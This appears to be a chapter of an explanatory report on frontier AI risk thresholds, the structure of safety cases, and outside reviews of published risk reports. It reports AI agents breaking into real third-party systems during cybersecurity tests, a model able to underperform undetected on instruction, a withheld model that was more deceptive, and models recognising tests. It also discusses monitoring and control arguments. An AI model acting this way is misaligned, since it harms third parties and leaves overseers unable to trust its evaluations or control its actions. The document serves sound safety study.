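Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. Astra often considered that the UK institute's hacking environment might be simulated, and the institute couldn't tell how much this affected Astra's actions. A model that attacks a target because it correctly believes the target is fake might leave a real one alone. But it might also mistake a real target for a fake one and attack it.

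### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI had to decide what to do about Astra before its tests were finished. In July 2026, other OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks to improve security.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, from expert assessments and a few days of test results. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all agentic use of the model, including in training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* noted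 that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models over cyber concerns.

Over the next few weeks, OpenAI's experts had Astra try to compromise a widely used browser and an operating system, both with strong defences. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but gave no technical advice. Astra found previously unknown flaws and compromised a version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to try the official release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra compromised the operating system within 12 hours.

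Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not break into any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI was right not to cite these failures as evidence that Astra was below a threshold that refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", because each result is only a lower bound on Astra's abilities, so a failure in one test doesn't cancel a success in another. Still, the public evidence from OpenAI's own experts covers one browser and one operating system, so concluding that Astra meets the "many" part of the threshold involves some extrapolation.

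On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the first the company had given to any model. By then OpenAI had restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra, but it kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. It released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first announcement.

For the release, OpenAI trained Astra to resist attempts to get around its refusals. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a fixed set of such attempts in cybersecurity, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used classifiers to check for misuse, added monitoring for misaligned actions, and applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky. Four outside companies searched for ways past the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious weakness. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber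 tools*, OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would also block some legitimate defensive work.

The "cannot rule out" rule worked in that OpenAI acted more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating. But OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as at release, and staff were already using Astra in ways that didn't meet the new security requirements. An earlier warning level would have given OpenAI time to prepare. The company also decided for itself that the safeguards were sufficient. Its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and the company justified the release mainly by Astra's better results in alignment tests.

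A few weeks later, OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Although OpenAI had released an earlier model with a dangerous ability after adding safeguards, it withheld this one, which had worse tendencies. That is consistent with its view that alignment has to be the first layer of protection against misaligned actions, with monitoring only the second.

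### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Developers can test some research abilities with tasks, as they do for hacking. Astra fixed 78 percent of a set of real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI considers this score below its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Anthropic's threshold concerns the overall pace of progress, so the company has to compare many models over time and judge how much of any speed-up came from AI.

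METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 on that question, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

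Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

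The cause is even harder to establish than the rate. When Claude Mythos Preview showed an unusually large jump in ability, Anthropic interviewed the people involved and credited human research, according to a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the later acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that share applies to the estimated rise from 1 to 1.9 times the earlier rate, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate. AI would then have sped up research by a factor of about 1.6, which is less than double. But Anthropic's threshold requires only that AI is a plausible cause of the doubling.

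Outsiders can't check most of this testing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were redacted.

In early November, Anthropic warned in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already met it, based on METR's report. Four days later, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. Its policy permits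 either basis.

Anthropic could have reached this conclusion earlier. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report called an overall factor above two plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Under the rule Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4, that uncertainty would have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed in August.

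## How a safety case is built

After testing a model, a developer still has to explain why the results justify releasing it. Companies in several other industries do this with a safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system "is safe for a given application in a given environment". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts this definition.

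Britain introduced formal safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Elsewhere, companies usually demonstrated safety by following detailed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules didn't make companies think through everything that could go wrong. Safety cases spread in response, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). Regulators may now have to approve a safety case before licensing an offshore platform, petrochemical plant or rail operator. Developers of aircraft and self-driving cars also use safety cases.

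Reviewers of a safety case start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them otherwise. If the developer tested for dangerous hacking skills and found none, it still has to show that its tests would have revealed those skills and that a model without them is safe enough to release. Listing the good practices it followed isn't enough, because a developer could follow them all and still release a dangerous model.

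Buhl and colleagues think this approach suits AI because regulators can't yet write detailed rules that would stay up to date. But it requires more judgement from reviewers, and outsiders find a long technical argument harder to check than compliance with a clear rule. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer, although most practitioners consider them effective.

### Objectives, arguments, evidence and scope

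Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts and sketch what each might contain for a large language model.

| Part | What the developer states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | What counts as safe enough | Less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people |
| Arguments | Why the evidence shows that the model meets the objectives | The model can't cause such an event because it doesn't reach any of a list of dangerous capabilities |
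| Evidence | The facts that support the arguments | Evaluation results, reports from outside red teams, expert judgements, forecasts of later improvements |
| Scope | The conditions under which the arguments hold | An online service open to anyone with a free account, with an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to staff |

The objective in this example is near the lenient end of the limits countries have set for accidents of that size, but it is still far stricter than anything a developer could demonstrate with current tests. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, therefore use a qualitative objective, "no unacceptable cyber risk". They accept that this leaves much room for interpretation, but think using a number would make safety cases seem more rigorous than they currently are.

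A developer could also use the capability thresholds in its frontier safety framework as the objective. The framework applies to all its models, whereas a safety case concerns one model in one setting. The developer would have to show that the model complies with the framework, and also justify the framework by explaining why a model below the thresholds is safe enough. Most developers would find the framework hard to justify, because they set their thresholds without first setting a risk tolerance.

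### From the top claim to the evidence

A top claim such as "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk" is too broad for any test to prove, so the developer breaks it down until each piece is specific enough to check. Goemans and colleagues use a notation called Claims-Arguments-Evidence, which arranges the pieces in a tree with the top claim at the root and evidence at the leaves.

Most of the arguments that connect the claims are decompositions or substitutions. In a decomposition, the developer splits a claim into parts, for example by dividing cyber risk into known and novel kinds of attack. In a substitution, the developer replaces a claim it can't test with a similar one it can. It might replace "the model is bad at finding flaws in power stations' software" with "the model fails this set of hacking exercises".

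Each step depends on an assumption, which the developer writes beside it as a side-claim. A decomposition works only if the parts cover everything, and a substitution works only if the exercises represent the real task. On the diagram, safety engineers also record "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence for it. Goal Structuring Notation, a more elaborate alternative, has separate symbols for goals, strategies, solutions, context, assumptions and justifications.

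### Types of argument

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) classify the arguments AI developers can make by asking why a robber might fail to steal a diamond. One possible reason is that the robber is an infant, who can't steal anything. In the corresponding inability argument, the developer claims that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.

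The robber might instead be in jail. The corresponding control argument is that the restrictions around a capable model prevent it from causing a catastrophe. A developer worried about malicious users would argue that its safeguards stop them from getting dangerous help. One worried about the model itself would argue that containment and oversight would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to cause it.

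A third kind of argument, the trustworthiness argument, claims that the model could cause harm but consistently behaves as intended. The developer has to show good behaviour in a wide variety of tests and explain why it will continue after release, when users will send requests that the testers never tried. A very rare request might trigger behaviour that no test revealed, or the model might have behaved well only because it detected the tests. Clymer and colleagues expect that ruling out both possibilities for advanced models will take fundamental research advances. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers may need evidence from inside the model as well as from its behaviour.

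Finally, in a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of an AI adviser that it has already shown to be trustworthy. In the diamond example, the head of a security firm might similarly vouch for the diamond's safety.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these arguments roughly in this order as models become more capable. Inability arguments are the easiest to make today, but they stop working when a model acquires the dangerous ability. OpenAI, for example, can no longer make such an argument for GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, because it has confirmed that Astra reached the company's Critical threshold.

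### An inability case, link by link

Goemans and colleagues' template is for a model that hasn't reached that point. In their main threat model, a technically able person with no security expertise uses an AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer claims that the model wouldn't make this person as capable as a cybersecurity apprentice.

Suppose apprentices without AI solve 40 percent of a set of hacking exercises, and non-experts with the model solve 18 percent. The developer thinks better tools and prompts could already add 8 percentage points, and a year of further improvements might add 7 more. Together, these gains would bring the non-experts' score to 33 percent, so the developer can argue that they will stay below apprentice level for a year. This argument is good only if every step from the measured score to the top claim holds.

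| Link | Claim | Doubt that would defeat it | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | If non-experts stay below apprentice level, cyber risk is acceptable | Many more unskilled attacks could do as much harm as a few skilled ones | A risk model that includes the number of attacks as well as attackers' skill |
| Threat models | The case covers the easiest routes to serious harm | The developer has missed one, perhaps because governments keep some methods secret | Review by a national cybersecurity agency |
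| Proxy tasks | The exercises are no harder than the real attack, and 40 percent is the right mark | The developer chose exercises that its model does badly on | Trials with people at each skill level, and outside approval of the exercises |
| Elicitation | At most 8 points of ability remain hidden | The testers used poor tools, or the model underperformed on purpose | Independent review of the test records, and further training on examples of success |
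| Results | Non-experts with the model solve 18 percent | The testers made mistakes in running or scoring the test | An independent rerun |
| Margin | Improvements will add at most 7 points in a year | A new tool adds more | Records of past gains, and continued testing after release |

The proxy tasks must be no harder than the real attack, because the developer wants to infer from a model's failure on them that attackers would fail in reality. If the tasks are harder, attackers might succeed with a model that failed every one. This requirement is easy to get backwards, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) includes the mistake in a checklist of biases. In the paper's example, the developer notices that it has picked an unusually hard task and replaces it with an easier one.

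Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest routes to harm because a model that can't help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is reasonable if harder attacks require the same skills at a higher level, but less convincing if experts need a different kind of help. A model that is too unreliable for a beginner might still save an expert weeks of work, since the expert can spot its mistakes. A developer should therefore test at least one threat model with skilled attackers before relying on this assumption.

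Deliberate underperformance has become a more serious doubt since the template appeared. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought models were very unlikely to be capable of it. OpenAI has since found that Astra could underperform undetected when instructed to. A developer can therefore no longer dismiss the doubt by saying that models lack the ability, though the finding doesn't show that Astra would underperform without being told to. The usual response is to train the model further on examples of people completing the tasks. If its scores still stay low, it probably lacks the skill. Clymer and colleagues warned in 2024 that researchers don't yet understand when this method works. For example, it might miss an ability if the model would solve the task differently from the people in the examples.

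A developer can't design a test for a kind of attack nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues therefore have the developer watch for new kinds of attack after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. They name two defeaters: the harm could happen before anyone reacts, and developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down. This part of the case is a promise to respond, which a developer can't keep once it has published the model's weights.

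### A case for safeguards against misuse

If a model has a dangerous ability, the developer can argue that its safeguards make the ability too hard to use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case for a hypothetical AI assistant. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000, and only attempts that last more than two weeks count.

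The developer first pays a red team to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and records how long each member takes to get each answer. Constant account bans would leave the red team little time to look for other weaknesses, so the developer measures the time lost to bans separately and adds it to the totals.

An "uplift model" converts these times into risk. If attackers make *a* attempts a year, a success causes average damage *D*, *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds, then the yearly risk is

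*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The assistant's marginal risk is the difference between *R* with the safeguarded assistant and *R* with no assistant. The safeguards reduce this difference by making each level of progress take longer, so more attackers give up before reaching it.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Ten novices a year attempt an attack, and those who finish the work have a 10 percent chance of success. Without the assistant, the work takes 40 weeks and 2 percent would finish. With an unprotected assistant, it takes 10 weeks and 40 percent would finish. With safeguards, it takes 30 weeks and 5 percent would finish. The expected number of successes per year is 0.02 without the assistant, 0.4 with the unprotected one, and 0.05 with the safeguarded one. The safeguards therefore cut the risk added by the assistant from 0.38 to 0.03 expected successes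 per year.

Users may find new ways past the safeguards after release, so Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep working. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. To check that a month is short enough, they simulate a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. In their example, risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, because novices need time to use the model's help. They acknowledge that this reasoning wouldn't work for an attack that needs only a few requests or a few days.

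Several claims in the case rest mainly on expert judgement, including that the test requests represent what attackers would ask and that the uplift model errs on the side of caution. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Another claim is that the assistant behaves in tests as it would in use. They give two reasons for this. The first is that models seem unable to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing, which is harder to accept now that models often recognise tests. The second, which still seems sound, is that a model with hidden aims would probably have no interest in helping novices cause mass harm.

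### How confident a developer can be

A safety case usually ends in a yes-or-no claim, but the people deciding on a release also need to know how likely the argument is to be right. Barrett and colleagues compare the claim to a weather forecaster's prediction of sunshine. If the forecaster is right 19 times out of 20, the confidence in that prediction is 95 percent.

If a safety case needs every link to hold, and the doubts about the links are independent, confidence in the whole case is the product of the confidences in each link. Five links at 95 percent each give 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. If the doubts are not independent, that confidence could be anywhere from 75 to 95 percent. It is lowest if no two links can fail together, because the five doubts of 5 percent then add up to 25 percent, and highest if a single underlying mistake would break all five links at once.

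Barrett and colleagues applied this arithmetic to the part of the cyber template that deals with novel attacks, which is only a small part of a full safety case. They expanded that part into a claim that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days, allowing one day for detection, five for revising the safety case, and one for withdrawal. They gave the argument's seven components illustrative confidences of 60 to 90 percent, which multiply to about 17 percent for the whole claim. To reach 95 percent, a developer would need about 99.3 percent confidence in each component, which they think would be extremely difficult.

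Multiplying the figures can also give a more careful case a lower score. If a reviewer notices an unstated assumption and the developer adds it as a sixth link at 95 percent, the total falls from 77 to 74 percent, even though the only change is that the case now states the assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method, allow assessors to adjust the figures upwards for a more rigorous case, but this makes the result more subjective. Simple multiplication also leaves out the benefit of several lines of evidence for the same claim. If either of two independent arguments would be enough, and each is 80 percent likely to be sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 96 percent.

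The inputs are also mostly guesses. Barrett and colleagues suggest using a panel of language models to make the estimates more reproducible. They would not necessarily be more accurate, as SaferAI found with its simulated cybersecurity experts. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend the arithmetic mainly for less critical systems.

It is more useful for deciding which doubt to resolve first. In Barrett and colleagues' example, resolving the doubt about detecting attacks would raise confidence from 17 to 25 percent, while resolving the doubt about withdrawing the model would raise it only to 20 percent. If both would take the same effort, the developer should work on detection first.

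The same arithmetic shows why ambitious objectives call for caution. If a developer argues that the yearly risk is below one in ten million but has only 77 percent confidence in the argument, there is a 23 percent chance that the argument is unsound. If it is unsound, the safety case gives no reason to think that the risk is low.

### Arguing the other side

The people who write a safety case usually want to show that the system is safe, so they are prone to confirmation bias. They may look for evidence that supports their claim and interpret ambiguous results in its favour. Buhl and colleagues recommend that separate teams write, review and stress-test the case. This helps, but all these teams work for a company that wants to release the model.

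Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that outside experts write an opposing "risk case", and that regulators hear both sides as if the AI system were on trial. They borrow the idea from Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, and thought safety cases should concentrate on how a system might fail. They also want regulators to fund the opposing experts, so that the case against release gets as much effort as the case for it.

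Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, not accompany them, and that the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. This is an objection to the proposal's name and history more than to having someone argue against a safety case. Established guidance already suggests that reviewers write "counter-cases". Barrett and colleagues (2026) followed this advice in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* and wrote three. To counter the original authors' bias, they set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

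Their review took six people one day a week for three months, or about four person-months. It was a single round with no extended exchange with the developer. Four person-months is little work for a company that trains frontier models, but three months is a long wait if the review begins only when the model is ready, so an opponent would need to start while the developer is still writing its case.

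### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without most of the practice behind it. In established industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system, while AI researchers mostly write about the decision to deploy. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing. AI developers who leave out this work can't cite the record of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power as a reason to trust their own.

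Feakins and colleagues also find faults in particular proposals. They note that Goemans and colleagues support a claim about novel attacks directly with evidence, without explaining why that evidence is sufficient. Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that safety cases be turned into hard standards where possible, which Feakins and colleagues think conflicts with the purpose of a flexible, case-by-case argument. They also warn that AI developers could end up with "paper safety", where a safety case is a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

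Their alternative is to begin with hazards, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons. The developer would first try to eliminate each hazard, then reduce the risk that remains, and record who accepted the rest and why. In their example, the developer needs arguments and evidence about each hazard from development, deployment and the period after release. For biological weapons, the evidence could include how the developer filtered the training data and how the finished model answered test questions.

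Defenders can reply that some of the early work covers a model's whole life. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers sketch the safety argument during development, use it to choose safeguards, and keep updating it after release. Clymer and colleagues' misuse safety case depends on continuous testing. Barrett and colleagues have already supplied some of the missing argument about novel attacks by dividing it into timed steps, which shows that this gap can be fixed.

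AI developers also have to rely more on test results than aircraft engineers, who choose each part and know how it fails, and so have more design evidence. Feakins and colleagues concede that AI lacks the industry standards from which engineers usually derive safety requirements, and that many established quantitative methods will be hard to apply to it. They also consider the recent work on AI safety cases valuable.

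These replies explain why developers rely so heavily on tests, but they don't excuse leaving out evidence that developers already have, such as what data they removed, which warnings staff raised during training, and who accepted each remaining risk. Ziosi and colleagues similarly find that new safety practices for frontier AI often fit poorly with established risk management and may undermine it. The critics are right that a safety case written only at the end will be weaker, because by then the developer can't change the early decisions that made the model dangerous.

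### When to reopen a case

A safety case applies only within its stated scope, so the developer should specify in advance what would take the model outside it. Buhl and colleagues suggest reviewing the case at fixed intervals and after events such as the discovery of a new way around the safeguards. In their example, the developer has to write a new case once better tools and prompts have improved the model by more than the improvement expected in one year, or once further training has used more than 10 percent of the original training compute. Wider access, such as releasing the weights of a model previously available only online, would also require a new case.

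In the worked inability case, the developer allowed for improvements of 7 percentage points over a year. If a free tool released after six months raised the score of non-experts using the model from 18 to 30 percent, the 12-point rise would exceed that allowance. The developer would have to reopen the case even though 30 percent is below the 40 percent threshold, because it could no longer argue that the remaining margin was enough.

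Evidence from outside the company can also undermine a claim. A trial might show that the exercises were harder than real attacks, or monitoring might show that safeguards block fewer requests than the developer assumed. Under the method Barrett and colleagues use, a single unresolved doubt, called a defeater, leaves the claim it concerns and every claim above it unsupported. The developer then has to disprove the doubt, change the system or the argument, or formally accept the doubt as a residual risk.

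Some triggers are predictable because they come from the developer's own plans. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that companies are trying to improve some of the abilities that their safety arguments say a model lacks, such as awareness of its own situation. The reviewers therefore wanted Google DeepMind to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate its argument, which it had not done.

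Clymer and colleagues (2024) recommend that independent auditors check whether a safety case still holds, and that regulators revoke approval immediately if it doesn't. This would partly address the incentive problem that Goemans and colleagues identified. A developer whose model is earning money has a strong reason to conclude that new evidence doesn't justify reopening the case. An auditor with no stake in the model would find it easier to disagree.

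## Published safety cases and their outside reviews

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published safety cases for its models. METR has reviewed several of them, at first from documents and interviews and later with staff working inside the company.

### From the pilot to the first Risk Report

The first case covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which the public was already using. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that these models' misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for obligations that Anthropic's policy might later impose.

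They made three main claims. Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or the evidence of its actions on such tasks. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. They also considered nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model that quietly does poor work on safety research or poisons the training data of its successors.

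For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, an internal critique by its Stress-Testing Team, sample test data and answers from key employees. METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version lists nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime.

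METR's main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. It thought Opus 4 could in theory act on misaligned aims "instinctually", without writing them down, so tests that look for suspicious reasoning would miss those aims. METR considered this unlikely because the model's abilities were so limited, but that reason gets weaker as new models become more capable.

The claim about complex tasks also went out of date quickly. By February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* for that model, Anthropic relied on its experience with earlier models, its alignment tests of the model, and the model's inability to undermine those tests. Anthropic still rated the risk "very low but not negligible", but more of the case now depended on how the model behaved when tested.

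METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the rating but questioned how much the alignment tests could detect. Opus 4.6 might have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested, and the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew of. METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

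That kind of evidence doesn't exist until after a release, so a developer can't use it to justify one. It was also less reassuring than it seemed. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a test in January, before METR wrote its review.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under version 3 of its policy, which requires a new report every three to six months. It covered several kinds of risk, including the risk that AI would automate research and development. Most of Anthropic's tests of research ability were saturated by then, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to assess this risk, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

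METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, up to about 17 percent of staff could still disagree, at 95 percent confidence. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and considered only full automation, although AI could speed up research dangerously before it replaced the researchers.

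On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was "very low". It accepted the conclusion because its own later tests supported it, as did the absence of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a key field. Anthropic was therefore probably right about the risk, but its report didn't provide enough evidence to show this, as a safety case should.

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and said it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low.

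### The August 2026 case on misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the company's models as of July 15. The part on misalignment focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally. Model 2 scored about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index. On a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Model 2 had not gone through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release.

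Anthropic calls a model's computation misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. The constitution is the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it occurs across a broad range of inputs, and "context-dependent" if it occurs in conditions so narrow that training and testing could miss it. It is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists.

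The argument starts by dividing the total risk into three parts:

*R* = *R*(covered) + *R*(other routes) + *R*(engineered).

The covered risk comes from misalignment that arises naturally and causes harm by one of eight routes, which are the pilot's nine without leaks that sabotage the developer. The second part is natural misalignment that causes harm in some other way, and the third is misalignment that a person or an AI system put there on purpose. Anthropic then divides the covered risk by kind of misalignment and multiplies three factors for each:

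*R*(covered) = sum of *p* × *h* × *u*.

Here *p* is the chance that this kind of misalignment exists, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the share of that harm that Anthropic would fail to prevent. The table follows the interpretation in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a forum post about the report.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm if it does | Share of harm not prevented |
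|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Low (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 1, which isn't in the table, is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. Most of the other claims depend on this one. If it is right, the fact that Anthropic hasn't seen severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none.

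Suppose Anthropic initially thought there was a 10 percent chance of pervasive misalignment, and its tests would reveal it nine times out of ten. A clean result would cut the chance to about 1 percent. If the model could hide its misalignment well enough that the tests would reveal it only one time in five, a clean result would only cut the chance to about 8 percent. Monitoring would probably catch less as well, so *p* and *u* would both be too low. The first limitation Anthropic lists for its case is that the model's covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

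Anthropic gives four reasons for Claim 3, on pervasive misalignment. First, earlier Claude models trained in similar ways showed nothing so severe. Second, when Anthropic deliberately trained models to be misaligned, their bad behaviour was easy to notice. Third, it thinks the particular training of Mythos 5 and Model 2 is unlikely to have produced such misalignment. Fourth, its alignment tests should have detected it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which made Anthropic less confident in the second reason.

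For most kinds of harm from internal use, Claim 5 depends on a chain of four steps. A misaligned model would probably make many harmful attempts, many would happen where Anthropic monitors, and staff would notice at least one and then stop the harm. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of being noticed, independently of the others, staff would notice at least one of 20 attempts 88 percent of the time. But if a single attempt were enough to do the damage, staff would have only a 10 percent chance of noticing it. Anthropic therefore argues separately about irreversible harms, such as a model copying its own weights to outside computers.

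Claims 7 and 8 are that the other two parts of the total are low. In the forum post's summary, Anthropic's argument about other routes to harm is that it tried its best to think of them and listed what it found. Anthropic argues that engineered misalignment would be hard to plant undetected and that few people would have a motive to plant it.

In the blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thezvi (Mowshowitz's pen name) welcomes the amount of new and sometimes alarming information and goes through Anthropic's claims one by one. Two of the objections seem especially strong. The first, to Claim 6, is that if pervasive misalignment exists, Anthropic has failed to detect it and so has probably also failed to protect against it. The second is that ruling out eight routes provides little evidence about a ninth, because Anthropic designed its defences with those eight in mind.

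thezvi also criticises the threat model for leaving out sloppy work and honest mistakes. An AI agent that corrupts a training run while pursuing some other goal could do as much damage as one that intends to.

The case is clearer than the pilot because a critic can point to the factor they dispute. But the factors are still rated in words rather than numbers, so multiplying "high" by "low" by "low" doesn't give a definite result.

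### Why the rating rose to "low"

Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic said its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, but that it had raised the rating to reflect its uncertainty.

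Anthropic had disclosed three such incidents on July 30. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed some relevant transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. These transcripts contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

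On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs of another cybersecurity test, and had affected real people and organisations. Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the Risk Report ten days later. It published its findings in October in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

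These incidents bear directly on Claim 5. Anthropic's argument assumes that staff would notice at least one of many bad actions, but they found the first three only in a retrospective search prompted by events at OpenAI. The actions occurred in evaluations, which Anthropic may have monitored less closely than its staff's everyday use of Claude. Still, the incidents are evidence about how quickly Anthropic notices bad actions, and they justify more than a small allowance for uncertainty.

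The overall risk rating may have had to rise anyway. As thezvi points out, Anthropic rated the risk from engineered misalignment as low rather than very low. The overall risk can't be lower than one of its parts, so it could not be "very low" either.

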